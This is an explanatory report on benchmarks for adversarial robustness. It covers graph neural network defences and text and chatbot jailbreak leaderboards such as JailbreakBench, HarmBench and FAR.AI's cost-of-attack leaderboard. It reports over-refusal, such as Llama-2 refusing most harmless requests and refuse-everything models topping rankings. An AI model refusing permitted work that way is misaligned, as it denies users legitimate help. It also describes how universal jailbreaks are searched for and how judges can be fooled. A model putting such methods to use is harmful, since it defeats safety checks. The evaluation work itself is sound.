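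## Testing defences again with tailored attacks: graphs

Research on graph neural networks allows an unusually direct comparison between fixed and tailored attacks. A public leaderboard with fixed attacks appeared in 2021, and another group soon re-tested seven popular defences with attacks designed for each. Three of the seven were also baselines on the leaderboard.

### What an attacker can change in a graph

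A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a citation graph, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's features describe the paper's text. A graph neural network usually classifies nodes, for example by predicting each paper's field. The standard type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), combines each node's features with those of its neighbours at every layer. After two layers, the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two citations away.

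An attacker can add or delete edges, change node features, or inject new nodes with their own edges. In a citation graph, a single new edge can change the predictions for both papers it joins and for many papers near them.

Evaluators have to combine the results of several attacks differently for graphs than for images. Each photograph in an image test has its own budget, so the evaluator can count it as a failure if any attack fools the model on it. An attack on a whole graph produces one altered graph, and all the nodes share one budget. If one altered graph fools the model on nodes 1–3 and another on nodes 4–6, an attacker may not be able to fool it on all six at once. The worst case is therefore the lowest accuracy on any single altered graph, unless the attacker targets one node at a time.

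Edges are also discrete, since two papers are either linked or not. Cora ML, a common test graph, has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, and an attacker could link or unlink any of about 3.1 million pairs of papers. A budget of 5% of the edges allows 253 changes, which an attacker can choose in roughly 10^1142 ways.

Gradient attacks treat each edge as a number between 0 and 1, then convert the result back into whole edges at the end. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this can fail. The gradient may point in the wrong direction for a complete change from 0 to 1, and two changes that each reduce the model's error may increase it when made together.

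An attack can be unrealistic even if it changes only a few edges. In a citation graph, for example, an author can choose which papers to cite but can't edit someone else's reference list. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes more generally that real attackers may not be free to change arbitrary edges.

### Attacks at test time and poisoned training graphs

In an evasion attack, the developer trains the network on the original graph and the attacker alters the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph first and the developer trains on the altered version. If A records the edges, X the features and y the labels, the poisoning attacker looks for an altered graph Ã within the budget Φ(A) that solves:

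$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde A,X),y\big)$$

In a poisoning attack, the network's weights θ* depend on the altered graph, so the attacker has to predict how each change will affect training. In an evasion attack, the weights are learned from the original graph and stay fixed.

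Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that if the test nodes are already in the training graph, a model could achieve perfect robustness in an evasion test by memorising the clean graph. Hiding the test nodes during training, which researchers call the inductive setting, prevents this.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) set up public leaderboards for evasion attacks in the inductive setting. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model or its defence. The attacker can change a limited share of the edges in one scenario and inject new nodes in the other, which the researchers consider more realistic. To attack the full test set of the smallest dataset, for instance, the attacker may add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each.

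They left out poisoning because they saw no sensible way to require that changes be unnoticeable. A developer who has the original graph can train on it, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the altered graph with. But a limit on the number of changed edges could represent the attacker's effort.

The benchmark (GRB) has five datasets. It divides test nodes into three levels of difficulty by their degree, the number of edges they have. Zheng and colleagues drop the 5% of nodes with the lowest degrees and the 5% with the highest, split the rest into thirds by degree and sample test nodes from each. The lowest third is "easy", meaning easy to attack, because one extra edge usually has more influence on a node with few neighbours.

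| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Average degree: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2,680 | 5,148 | 1.5, 3.0, 5.2 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 3,191 | 4,172 | 1.0, 1.7, 3.8 |
| Flickr (images) | 89,250 | 449,878 | 5.0, 6.0, 11.0 |
| Reddit (posts) | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 29.2, 68.4, 151.0 |
| AMiner (citations) | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 2.0, 5.1, 13.3 |

A node's degree makes a large difference. On AMiner, the strongest attack lowered the accuracy of an undefended graph attention network (GAT) by 17.5 points on easy nodes, 5.9 on medium and 1.9 on hard.

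GRB ranks attacks as well as defences. For a defence, it sorts the accuracies under the n attacks from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, and computes:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/j^2}$$

An attack's score uses the same weights, with the largest applied to the most robust defence, and a lower score is better. The AMiner leaderboard has five attacks and also counts accuracy on the unaltered graph, so a defence's score gives 67% of the weight to the strongest attack and 17% to the second strongest. The GAT's accuracy was 56.6% under the strongest attack, but its score was 59.4%. Adding useless attacks would slightly raise a defence's score but could not raise its lowest accuracy. However, ranking the ten defences listed on this leaderboard by their lowest accuracy would give the same order.

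GRB has stricter reproducibility rules than RobustBench, which lets developers keep their model weights private. GRB publishes the trained models, attack settings and altered graphs, and anyone can reproduce a result with one command. Researchers can submit new attacks and defences through an online form.

### What the leaderboard showed in 2021

Two general techniques did better than the dedicated defences: layer normalisation, which rescales each node's features between layers, and adversarial training with injected nodes. No model was best on every dataset.

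The AMiner winner was a GAT with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 67.93% on the unaltered graph and 67.69% under the strongest attack. Injecting nodes with random features lowered it almost as much, to 67.72%, and the other three attacks left accuracy slightly higher than with no attack.

The network may really be that robust, or the attacks may have been unsuitable. Zheng and colleagues built all the gradient attacks on an undefended GCN and transferred the altered graphs to the other models, so none of these attacks was tailored to the defence it faced.

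### Seven defences under tailored attacks

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested what such transferred attacks miss. They sorted 49 published defences by method and chose seven that covered the main approaches, usually the most cited of each kind. They chose these before running any experiments and reported every result, so they couldn't pick only the weak defences.

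They excluded adversarial training, partly because a tailored poisoning attack on it would need enormous computation. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about GRB's AMiner winner.

Their attacker knows the whole model and can change only edges. The table shows the main adaptation for each defence.

| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Uses only edges that survive the filter |
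| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the graph's strongest overall patterns | Favours edges that fit those patterns |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Trains several copies with different random seeds, so the attack doesn't depend on one seed |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Restores gradients that the filter blocks |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Attacks the model directly, with one setting changed for numerical stability |
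| GRAND | Trains on randomly reduced features | Fixes the randomness and starts from an attack on ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Extends a distance calculation to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

SVD-GCN shows what this work involves. The defence replaces the table of edges A with a low-rank approximation, LRA(A), which discards fine detail. Ordinary attacks waste their budget on edges that the approximation removes, and its gradients are very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a simpler formula during the search, where δA is the attacker's change:

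$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W$$

The weight W for each edge estimates how much of the change will survive, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. This gave useful gradients and led the attack to link nodes that already had many neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues then tested the altered graph on the unmodified defence. A first working version took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

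For attacks on the whole graph, they measured how far accuracy stayed above that of a network that ignores edges altogether. If c(b) is accuracy at budget b and a is the accuracy of the network without edges, the score before scaling is:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db$$

The integral stops at b₀, where the graph network does no better than a model that ignores the graph. This means a model gets no credit for withstanding changes to edges by discarding every edge. For attacks on individual nodes, they used the ordinary area under the accuracy curve.

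Tailored attacks lowered these scores by an average of 40%, in relative terms, compared with attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN did worst. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML (about 100) pushed its accuracy below 24%.

Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole graph. Most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their developers had reported.

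The comparison seems fair to the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the settings of the GCN and most defences to make them more robust. All the results are upper bounds on robustness, but the GCN's is probably the tightest because researchers had designed the standard attacks for it. Better attacks might therefore lower the defences' scores further. In the evasion tests, the models were also trained on graphs containing the test nodes, which would tend to raise the defences' scores.

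The evidence is also narrow because the main experiments used only Cora ML and Citeseer, each with fewer than 2,500 nodes. GRB's finding that RGCN and GNNGuard were generally more robust than ordinary networks is compatible with these results, because GRB's attackers didn't know the defence.

### Stored attacks as a unit test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a "unit test", a programmer's term for a quick automatic check. Anyone can run a new defence on these graphs before designing a tailored attack. If one graph removes the supposed gain in robustness, the defence has failed, because that graph is a permitted attack.

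Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried each attack on the other models, the attack designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases. A tailored attack breaks SVD-GCN almost completely, but SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test if the collection had left out the graphs made for it. Attacks on SVD-GCN link well-connected nodes, while deleting edges is unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Breaking a defence with a new weakness may require a kind of change that no stored graph contains. Developers could also tune a defence to a public collection.

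Some later studies still rely on ready-made graphs. *β-GNN* (2025) tested against Nettack, a standard attack, using graphs from earlier work. *RGDM* (2026) went further and let an attacker alter the final graph that its defence produces before training. The defence still helped, but the paper cautions that this result doesn't certify it against arbitrary white-box attacks.

*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that many graph defences fail because they identify malicious edges by a single property, such as linking dissimilar nodes, and an attacker who knows the property can avoid it. The paper describes replacing these hand-chosen rules with a detector trained on attacked edges. An attacker could still search for edges that evade the detector, so it needs a tailored test too.

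### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

A stronger general-purpose attack would reduce the need to tailor attacks to each defence. EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses a genetic search like the ones for tabular data and malware, so it can attack any defence without first repairing the defence's gradients. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, which was usually PRBCD, a gradient method that scales to large graphs.

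Much of EvA's strength comes from its objective. On Cora ML with a 5% budget, a basic genetic search left accuracy at 78.9%. Using accuracy itself as the quantity to minimise reduced this to 54.0%, and choosing mutations near the target nodes brought it to 53.0%. At budgets of about 5%, many models, including some defended ones, became less accurate than a network that ignores the graph. Soft-Median stayed above that level until the budget reached at least 20%, which supports the earlier finding that it has some real robustness. EvA evaluates the model many times, so it suits a leaderboard maintainer better than an attacker who can make only a few queries.

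In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. They included poisoning, attacks on individual nodes, and graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, all of which GRB lacks.

GNNGuard was the best defence that Ngo and colleagues tested on graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class. An attacker who changed one edge at test time fooled it on only 5.0% of target nodes. But they assumed that attackers don't know the defence, and left out attacks designed to get around its central mechanism. Their result doesn't contradict the 2023 study, where GNNGuard wasn't one of the two defences that kept some advantage.

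One of their results suggests that the standard attacks were a poor fit for the defended models. A simple attack that chose edges from node degrees and features, without using a model or gradients, was the most successful in 19 of 45 evasion settings with defences. Ngo and colleagues question how much the more complex attacks have achieved. A leaderboard could treat such a result as a warning, as RobustBench does when Square Attack beats gradient-based attacks.

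GNNGuard also got a perfect score on one dataset, but only because it removed every edge, which meant no attack on the edges could change its answers. Ngo and colleagues attacked only nodes that the model had classified correctly, so any loss of clean accuracy didn't lower its score. The model would have earned no credit under the measure used by Mujkanovic and colleagues.

Results also depend on which nodes are attacked. Ngo and colleagues found that attacks fooled undefended networks on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most edges, and warned that tests which neglect such nodes exaggerate the danger. However, they gave every node the same budget of one to five changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to a node's number of edges and found that well-connected nodes were no harder to fool. Leaderboard designers have to decide which budget reflects the effort a real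 attack would take.

### When a fixed attack can anchor a leaderboard

A fixed attack is a sound basis for ranking defences only once tests have shown that tailored attacks rarely lower accuracy much further. Maintainers can run these tests before launch by following the 2023 study: choosing defences from every major family in advance, designing an attack for each, and publishing the difference from the fixed attack's results. They should compare that difference with the gaps between entries. If tailored attacks often lower accuracy by a further ten points and neighbouring entries differ by two, the ranking is a poor guide to which defences are more robust.

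The graph attacks transferred from a GCN fail this test for a white-box threat model. A search like EvA is a better candidate, but somebody should first run it against the seven defences and compare its results with those of the tailored attacks. Families of defences that nobody has tested this way, including adversarial training on graphs, should be marked as provisional. A new kind of defence would need its own tailored attack before maintainers could trust its rank. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the defence's developers should make the first serious attempt to break it.

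## Ranking language models without a distance measure

The number of words an attacker changes in a sentence is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in a sentence about a medicine changes one word and reverses the claim, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. Limiting the number of changed words therefore doesn't keep the true label fixed, just as limiting changed fields in a table doesn't.

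Chatbot failures are also harder to detect than image classifier failures. A program can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but someone has to read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it helps with something harmful.

### Altered sentences that people reject

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark for models that classify text. It covers five standard tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions ask the same thing. People wrote some of its sentences, but most came from automatic attacks on three models.

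Wang and colleagues filtered the automatic results in two stages. Programs discarded sentences that didn't fool all three models, and sentences in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining sentence, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label. The table gives averages for the five word-level attacks.

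| Task | Programs removed | People removed | Kept | Share that people rejected, of those they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Inference (RTE) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

The last column is the better measure of how often the altered sentences change the meaning or mislead people. Without human checks, more than half of these sentences would have had a doubtful label, and a model that correctly noticed a changed meaning would have counted as fooled. Wang and colleagues put the figure at around 90%, which is too high because it includes sentences that programs removed for failing to fool all three models, a test that has nothing to do with meaning.

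People rejected 22% to 54% of the sentences altered with misspellings, depending on the task, but 57% to 78% of those in which an attack had replaced words with supposed synonyms. Another attack uses a language model to find words that fit a gap. "Good" and "bad" often fit the same gap, so this attack needs a separate dictionary to exclude opposites. Some odd sentences also passed the checks. In one question about people who have influenced your life, the attack changed "influenced" to "infected".

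Models did badly on the sentences that remained. The best, DeBERTa, averaged 92.67 on the ordinary tasks and 60.86 on AdvGLUE, while ELECTRA fell from 93.16 to 41.69. Such drops are partly due to how the sentences were selected, because the benchmark keeps only those that fooled BERT-type and RoBERTa-type models. ELECTRA wasn't one of those models, so its 51-point drop shows that different models share many weaknesses. But the sentences are fixed, like the stored graphs in the 2023 graph study, so an attack designed for ELECTRA could lower its score further.

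### A list of requests instead of a budget

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give help it would normally refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task for a harmful goal G as:

$$\text{find } P\in\mathcal{T}^*\ \text{ such that }\ \mathrm{JUDGE}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G\big)=\text{true}$$

P is the prompt, and 𝒯* contains every text of any length. The perturbation set is therefore unlimited, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input. The goal has to stay fixed, so the validity check applies to the answer instead of the prompt. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of goals for which the judge finds that the attack worked.

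JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, both replace the test images with a fixed list of harmful behaviours.

| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Labelled images | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones | 510 harmful behaviours |
| Attacks | AutoAttack on every model | Any attack that researchers send in | A common set of 18 methods |
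| What decides success | The true label | Llama-3-70B, a language model | A specially trained language model, or a text match for copyright |
| Length of answer tested | – | 150 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Several attacks | Worst case for each input | Listed separately | Averaged |

When choosing behaviours for HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also wanted requests that a search engine couldn't easily answer. One of them spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 requests from an older collection and found answers to half, but found none for 20 HarmBench requests that come with their own background text.

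Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length can also change success rates, by up to 30% under an older scoring method, yet earlier papers hadn't standardised it. The two benchmarks still use different lengths, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

To submit an attack to JailbreakBench, researchers send in their prompts and the attack's settings, and state what access to the model the attack needs. The benchmark stores the prompts with the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, so anyone can check a result. Researchers can also add defences and can propose new models if the weights are public. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and forbids tuning an attack or defence on the other 410.

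### What the two benchmarks took from RobustBench

JailbreakBench is a direct descendant of RobustBench. Five of RobustBench's eight developers worked on it, and its leaderboard website uses RobustBench's code. But it has no standard attack and does not restrict the type of model. Chao and colleagues expected attackers to need a different method for each defence, so they standardised the defences and the scoring instead.

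The first results support that decision. On Llama-2, three of the four baseline attacks succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of the harmful requests, and the fourth on 90%. A leaderboard that ran only the first three would have shown Llama-2 as almost perfectly robust.

They acknowledge that their tests of defences were weaker, because they reused prompts made for the undefended models. In these tests, the Erase-and-Check defence reduced the fourth attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 90% to 25%. In 2025, researchers using stronger adaptive attacks overcame most of the published defences they tested.

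Mazeika and colleagues cite RobustBench but don't present it as the basis for their design. Their common set of attacks is still closer to AutoAttack than anything in JailbreakBench is. The main difference is that they rank models by the average success rate over all attacks, which hides the worst case. They found that every model was weak against at least one attack. Results for their own defended model also show how much the choice of attacks matters. The GCG attack, which they had used to train it, succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, but Llama 2 7B was more robust when averaged over all attacks.

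Ranking models by success rates on harmful requests can also put useless ones at the top, as happened on TabularBench, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests meant to catch this. Each matches a harmful one in topic, for example asking about businesses that misused charitable donations instead of how to set up a fake charity. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, and Vicuna refused 9%. The maintainers flag an entry only if it refuses more than 90%, so a model could refuse most of them without being flagged. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) instead scores models on both how reliably they refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones.

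### How often judges agree with people

A chatbot benchmark uses a judge instead of true labels, so the judge's mistakes directly affect the ranking. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 prompt-answer pairs. Three experts had labelled 200 of these, with about 95% agreement, and the other 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless answers marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
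|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Matching of set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Phrase matching, which early studies used to detect jailbreaks, is hardly better than chance. Llama Guard has the lowest false alarm rate, but it misses most jailbreaks, so it would make every model look safer than it is.

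HarmBench's judge beat all the existing judges in Mazeika and colleagues' own comparison but did worse here, largely because it flagged many of the 100 harmless examples. A judge's accuracy on one collection is thus a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Error rates also depend on the answers a model gives. Two attacks scored 0% on Llama-2, but no attack could score much below 11.6% if the Llama-3-70B judge wrongly flagged that share of all harmless answers. The judge evidently classifies plain refusals correctly and makes its mistakes on less obvious answers.

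The benchmarks also give the judge different criteria. HarmBench counts a faulty program as a successful attack if the model clearly tried to write a harmful one. This separates a model's willingness to help from its ability, but it is a weaker measure of the danger.

Attackers could also learn to fool the judge instead of the chatbot. JailbreakBench therefore bans submissions that use its judge while searching for prompts, and its maintainers may check suspicious entries by hand. JailbreakBench and HarmBench both use judges with public weights. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a company can change a closed model without warning or withdraw it within a year, after which nobody could reproduce the old scores.

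### Public prompts and closed models

Stored prompts make results reproducible, but developers can train on them. Chao and colleagues hope they will, since this should make models safer. Training on the prompts also makes them less useful as a test. One widely shared prompt worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked that prompt because it was popular. Resistance to a known prompt may therefore show only that the developer has seen it.

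MLCommons, an industry consortium, built a benchmark that relies on public attacks. Its score is the difference between a model's rate of safe answers in ordinary use and its rate under attack. This can favour a model that is already unsafe in ordinary use. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, although the second is safer in both conditions. The gap needs to be reported alongside the rate of safe answers under attack.

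Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker scores 54 models on the chance that a single attempt gets past their safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. A single attempt is a lenient test because a real attacker can try again.

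RobustBench's maintainers keep each model's weights, so they can rerun a test years later. They can't do this with the leading chatbots, whose developers offer access only through a paid interface. Without the weights, outsiders can't run white-box attacks on these models, and the system behind the interface may change between tests. Testing through the interface has the advantage of also covering the filters and monitors around the model.

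### The attacker's cost as the score

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that does not limit how much an attacker can change the input. RobustBench sets such a limit and measures how often the model withstands attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the attacker's success rate and estimates how much an attacker would spend to reach it. Kireev and colleagues had also priced attacks on tabular data, but they used the price to limit the attacker rather than to score the model.

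The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. To save money, they tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain and continued to 24 and then 72 only if it worked on at least half.

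| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spend per random find | Estimated cost to find one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 in every domain |

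The average spend is the total cost of testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The last column comes from a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, runs the full test of 103 only on those that work at least half the time, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is:

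$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r$$

Here c̄ is the average price of a query, s̄ is the share of candidates that pass the short test, |V| is the number of candidates, and w_v is the probability that candidate v passes both tests. The factor r is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful candidates are nearly identical.

Suppose a query costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates pass the short test, and the probabilities w_v for 1,000 candidates add up to 20. Each candidate then takes an average of 17.5 queries, which cost 35 cents, and the attacker tries about 50 candidates. With r = 1.5, the expected cost is about $26.

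If no candidate succeeds, the sum of w_v is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set the sum to 3, which is roughly the largest value still plausible at 95% confidence when no successes are found. The figure of $14,200 comes from this substitution.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives simpler figures that need some correction. It reports that Grok and Gemini each cost under $300 to break. That is true of the average spend, but the more careful estimate for Gemini is above $300 in every domain. It also states that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain tested. However, the technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain, and it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

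### What may bias the cost

The tests used only fixed prompts, which did not adapt to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later versions because they cost more to run, although they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound for someone using this toolkit, and a different method might be cheaper. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. Davies measures effort in expert time instead of dollars, and describes models for which the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

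FAR.AI's cost figures cover only the queries, not the work of building the toolkit or the time of a skilled attacker, so they are too low for someone starting from nothing. They may be too high for an expert who already has the tools. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. AI agents that write attacks could make such expertise cheaper.

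If robustness is measured by the cost of a successful attack, a developer that halved its price per query would make its model appear half as robust with no change to its safeguards. Publishing the expected number of queries next to the cost would avoid this.

The lower bound is also hard to interpret, because it is $14,200 both for attackers who run the short test first and for those who give every candidate the full test. For Grok and Gemini, running the short test first cut the estimated cost to between a fifth and an eleventh of the full-test cost. By the published formula, it should also greatly reduce the bound, since an attacker who drops nearly every candidate after 8 queries spends far less than one who runs all 103. The claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold is therefore less certain than the ranking, which the counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0 support without any cost estimates.

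The judge probably makes models look safer than they are. It combines three scores from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model. Its verdicts matched people's on 89.0% of 600 answers, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks while flagging 2.3% of harmless answers. If those rates applied to every attack, one that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and fall below the 75% threshold.

The effect could be largest in biology, where the judge missed a third of the jailbreaks. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. This might help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert candidates passed the biology threshold on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The judge may miss fewer answers when an attack works well.

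Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the judge's miss rates for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%) are similar. But the 200 answers they checked from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no confirmed jailbreaks, so the miss rate for those families is unknown. Hand-checking the answers that came closest to counting as jailbreaks would help settle this.

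All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would share first place. Under the 75% threshold, every universal jailbreak within a domain also counts as equally serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A leaderboard using these grades could report the cost of finding a jailbreak at each level of severity.

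## Hidden test data, submissions and upkeep

Gray Swan hides its test requests from the developers whose models it ranks. RobustBench publishes its test images and its attack, so anyone can run the whole test before submitting a model. Researchers call both kinds of test "held-out", but they use the term for three different safeguards.

### Three meanings of held-out

Test data is usually called held out if the model was not trained on it. Organisers can also hide the data from entrants, who then can't check their score while adjusting a model. They can separately hide the attack, which stops entrants from designing a defence that exploits its weaknesses.

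| Benchmark | Data kept out of training | Data hidden from entrants | Attack hidden from entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Yes, on trust | No | No |
| TabularBench | Yes, on trust | No | No |
| ELSA's Android contest | Yes, on trust | No | No |
| 2017 NeurIPS contest | Yes | Yes | Mostly, since rival teams wrote the attacks |

For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random and published the list of selected images. Their rules require submitters to provide a paper and a checkpoint, but not proof of what training data the model used.

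In tabular data, a field can reveal the answer even when the test rows are kept out of training. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many public versions of the Lending Club loan data have this fault, which makes prediction trivial. For example, a field for money recovered after a default shows that the borrower defaulted. The researchers removed every field that a lender wouldn't have at the time of the loan request.

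RobustBench relies on repeated testing rather than hidden test data. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves, so developers can't invent a score, and chance hardly affects the result. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of each model's scores was at most 0.018 points.

The column for best known robust accuracy partly serves the purpose of a hidden attack, since developers can't prepare a finished model for an attack that someone invents later. But it only works if somebody runs that attack. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, RobustBench lists a figure below AutoAttack's for 16 of 99 models. Twelve of these figures come from the developers' own tests and are lower by at most 0.37 points. The other four come from attacks better suited to the model and are lower by 2.2 to 11.1 points. The remaining 83 models may be as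 robust as they look, or nobody may have attacked them seriously. Recording failed attacks would help readers tell the difference.

### Have models adapted to the public test?

Developers can overfit to a public test set without training on it. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions of a model and submit the one with the highest test score. With true robust accuracy p and n test inputs, the winner's score will be too high by about:

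$$1.87\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The factor 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If 20 versions of a model all have a true robust accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best score will exceed 70% by an average of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 4.2 points on the 407 botnet connections in TabularBench. The excess is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. Even so, there is more reason to hide the critical cases on a tabular leaderboard that has few of them than to hide RobustBench's images.

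Researchers can check for overfitting by testing models on new images. Recht and colleagues collected a new CIFAR-10 test set called CIFAR-10.1. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), models' ordinary accuracy on the new images follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the old ones. Croce and colleagues found a similar pattern for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and two other variants of the data. A model that owed its rank to overfitting the old images should fall well below the line.

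*OODRobustBench* (2024) extends this check to 23 changes in the data and six in the type of attack. Robustness dropped severely, but a model's score on the original test still strongly predicted its score on the new ones. The drop alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the new data may be harder.

These results support the broad order of the leaderboard but not the order of models with similar scores. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0% to 74%, and the correlation over that range could easily be strong despite an error of one point. The 2021 check also came before the current leaders, which rely much more on synthetic images.

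A separate risk is that models adapt to AutoAttack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) used a simple detector of unusual frequency patterns to catch nearly all of AutoAttack's altered images at a budget of 8/255. The paper concludes that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at this budget. That conclusion is doubtful, because a white-box attacker could also adapt to the detector, as Tramèr and colleagues did with other detectors. Still, the result means that a model could learn to recognise AutoAttack's images and stay vulnerable to different ones.

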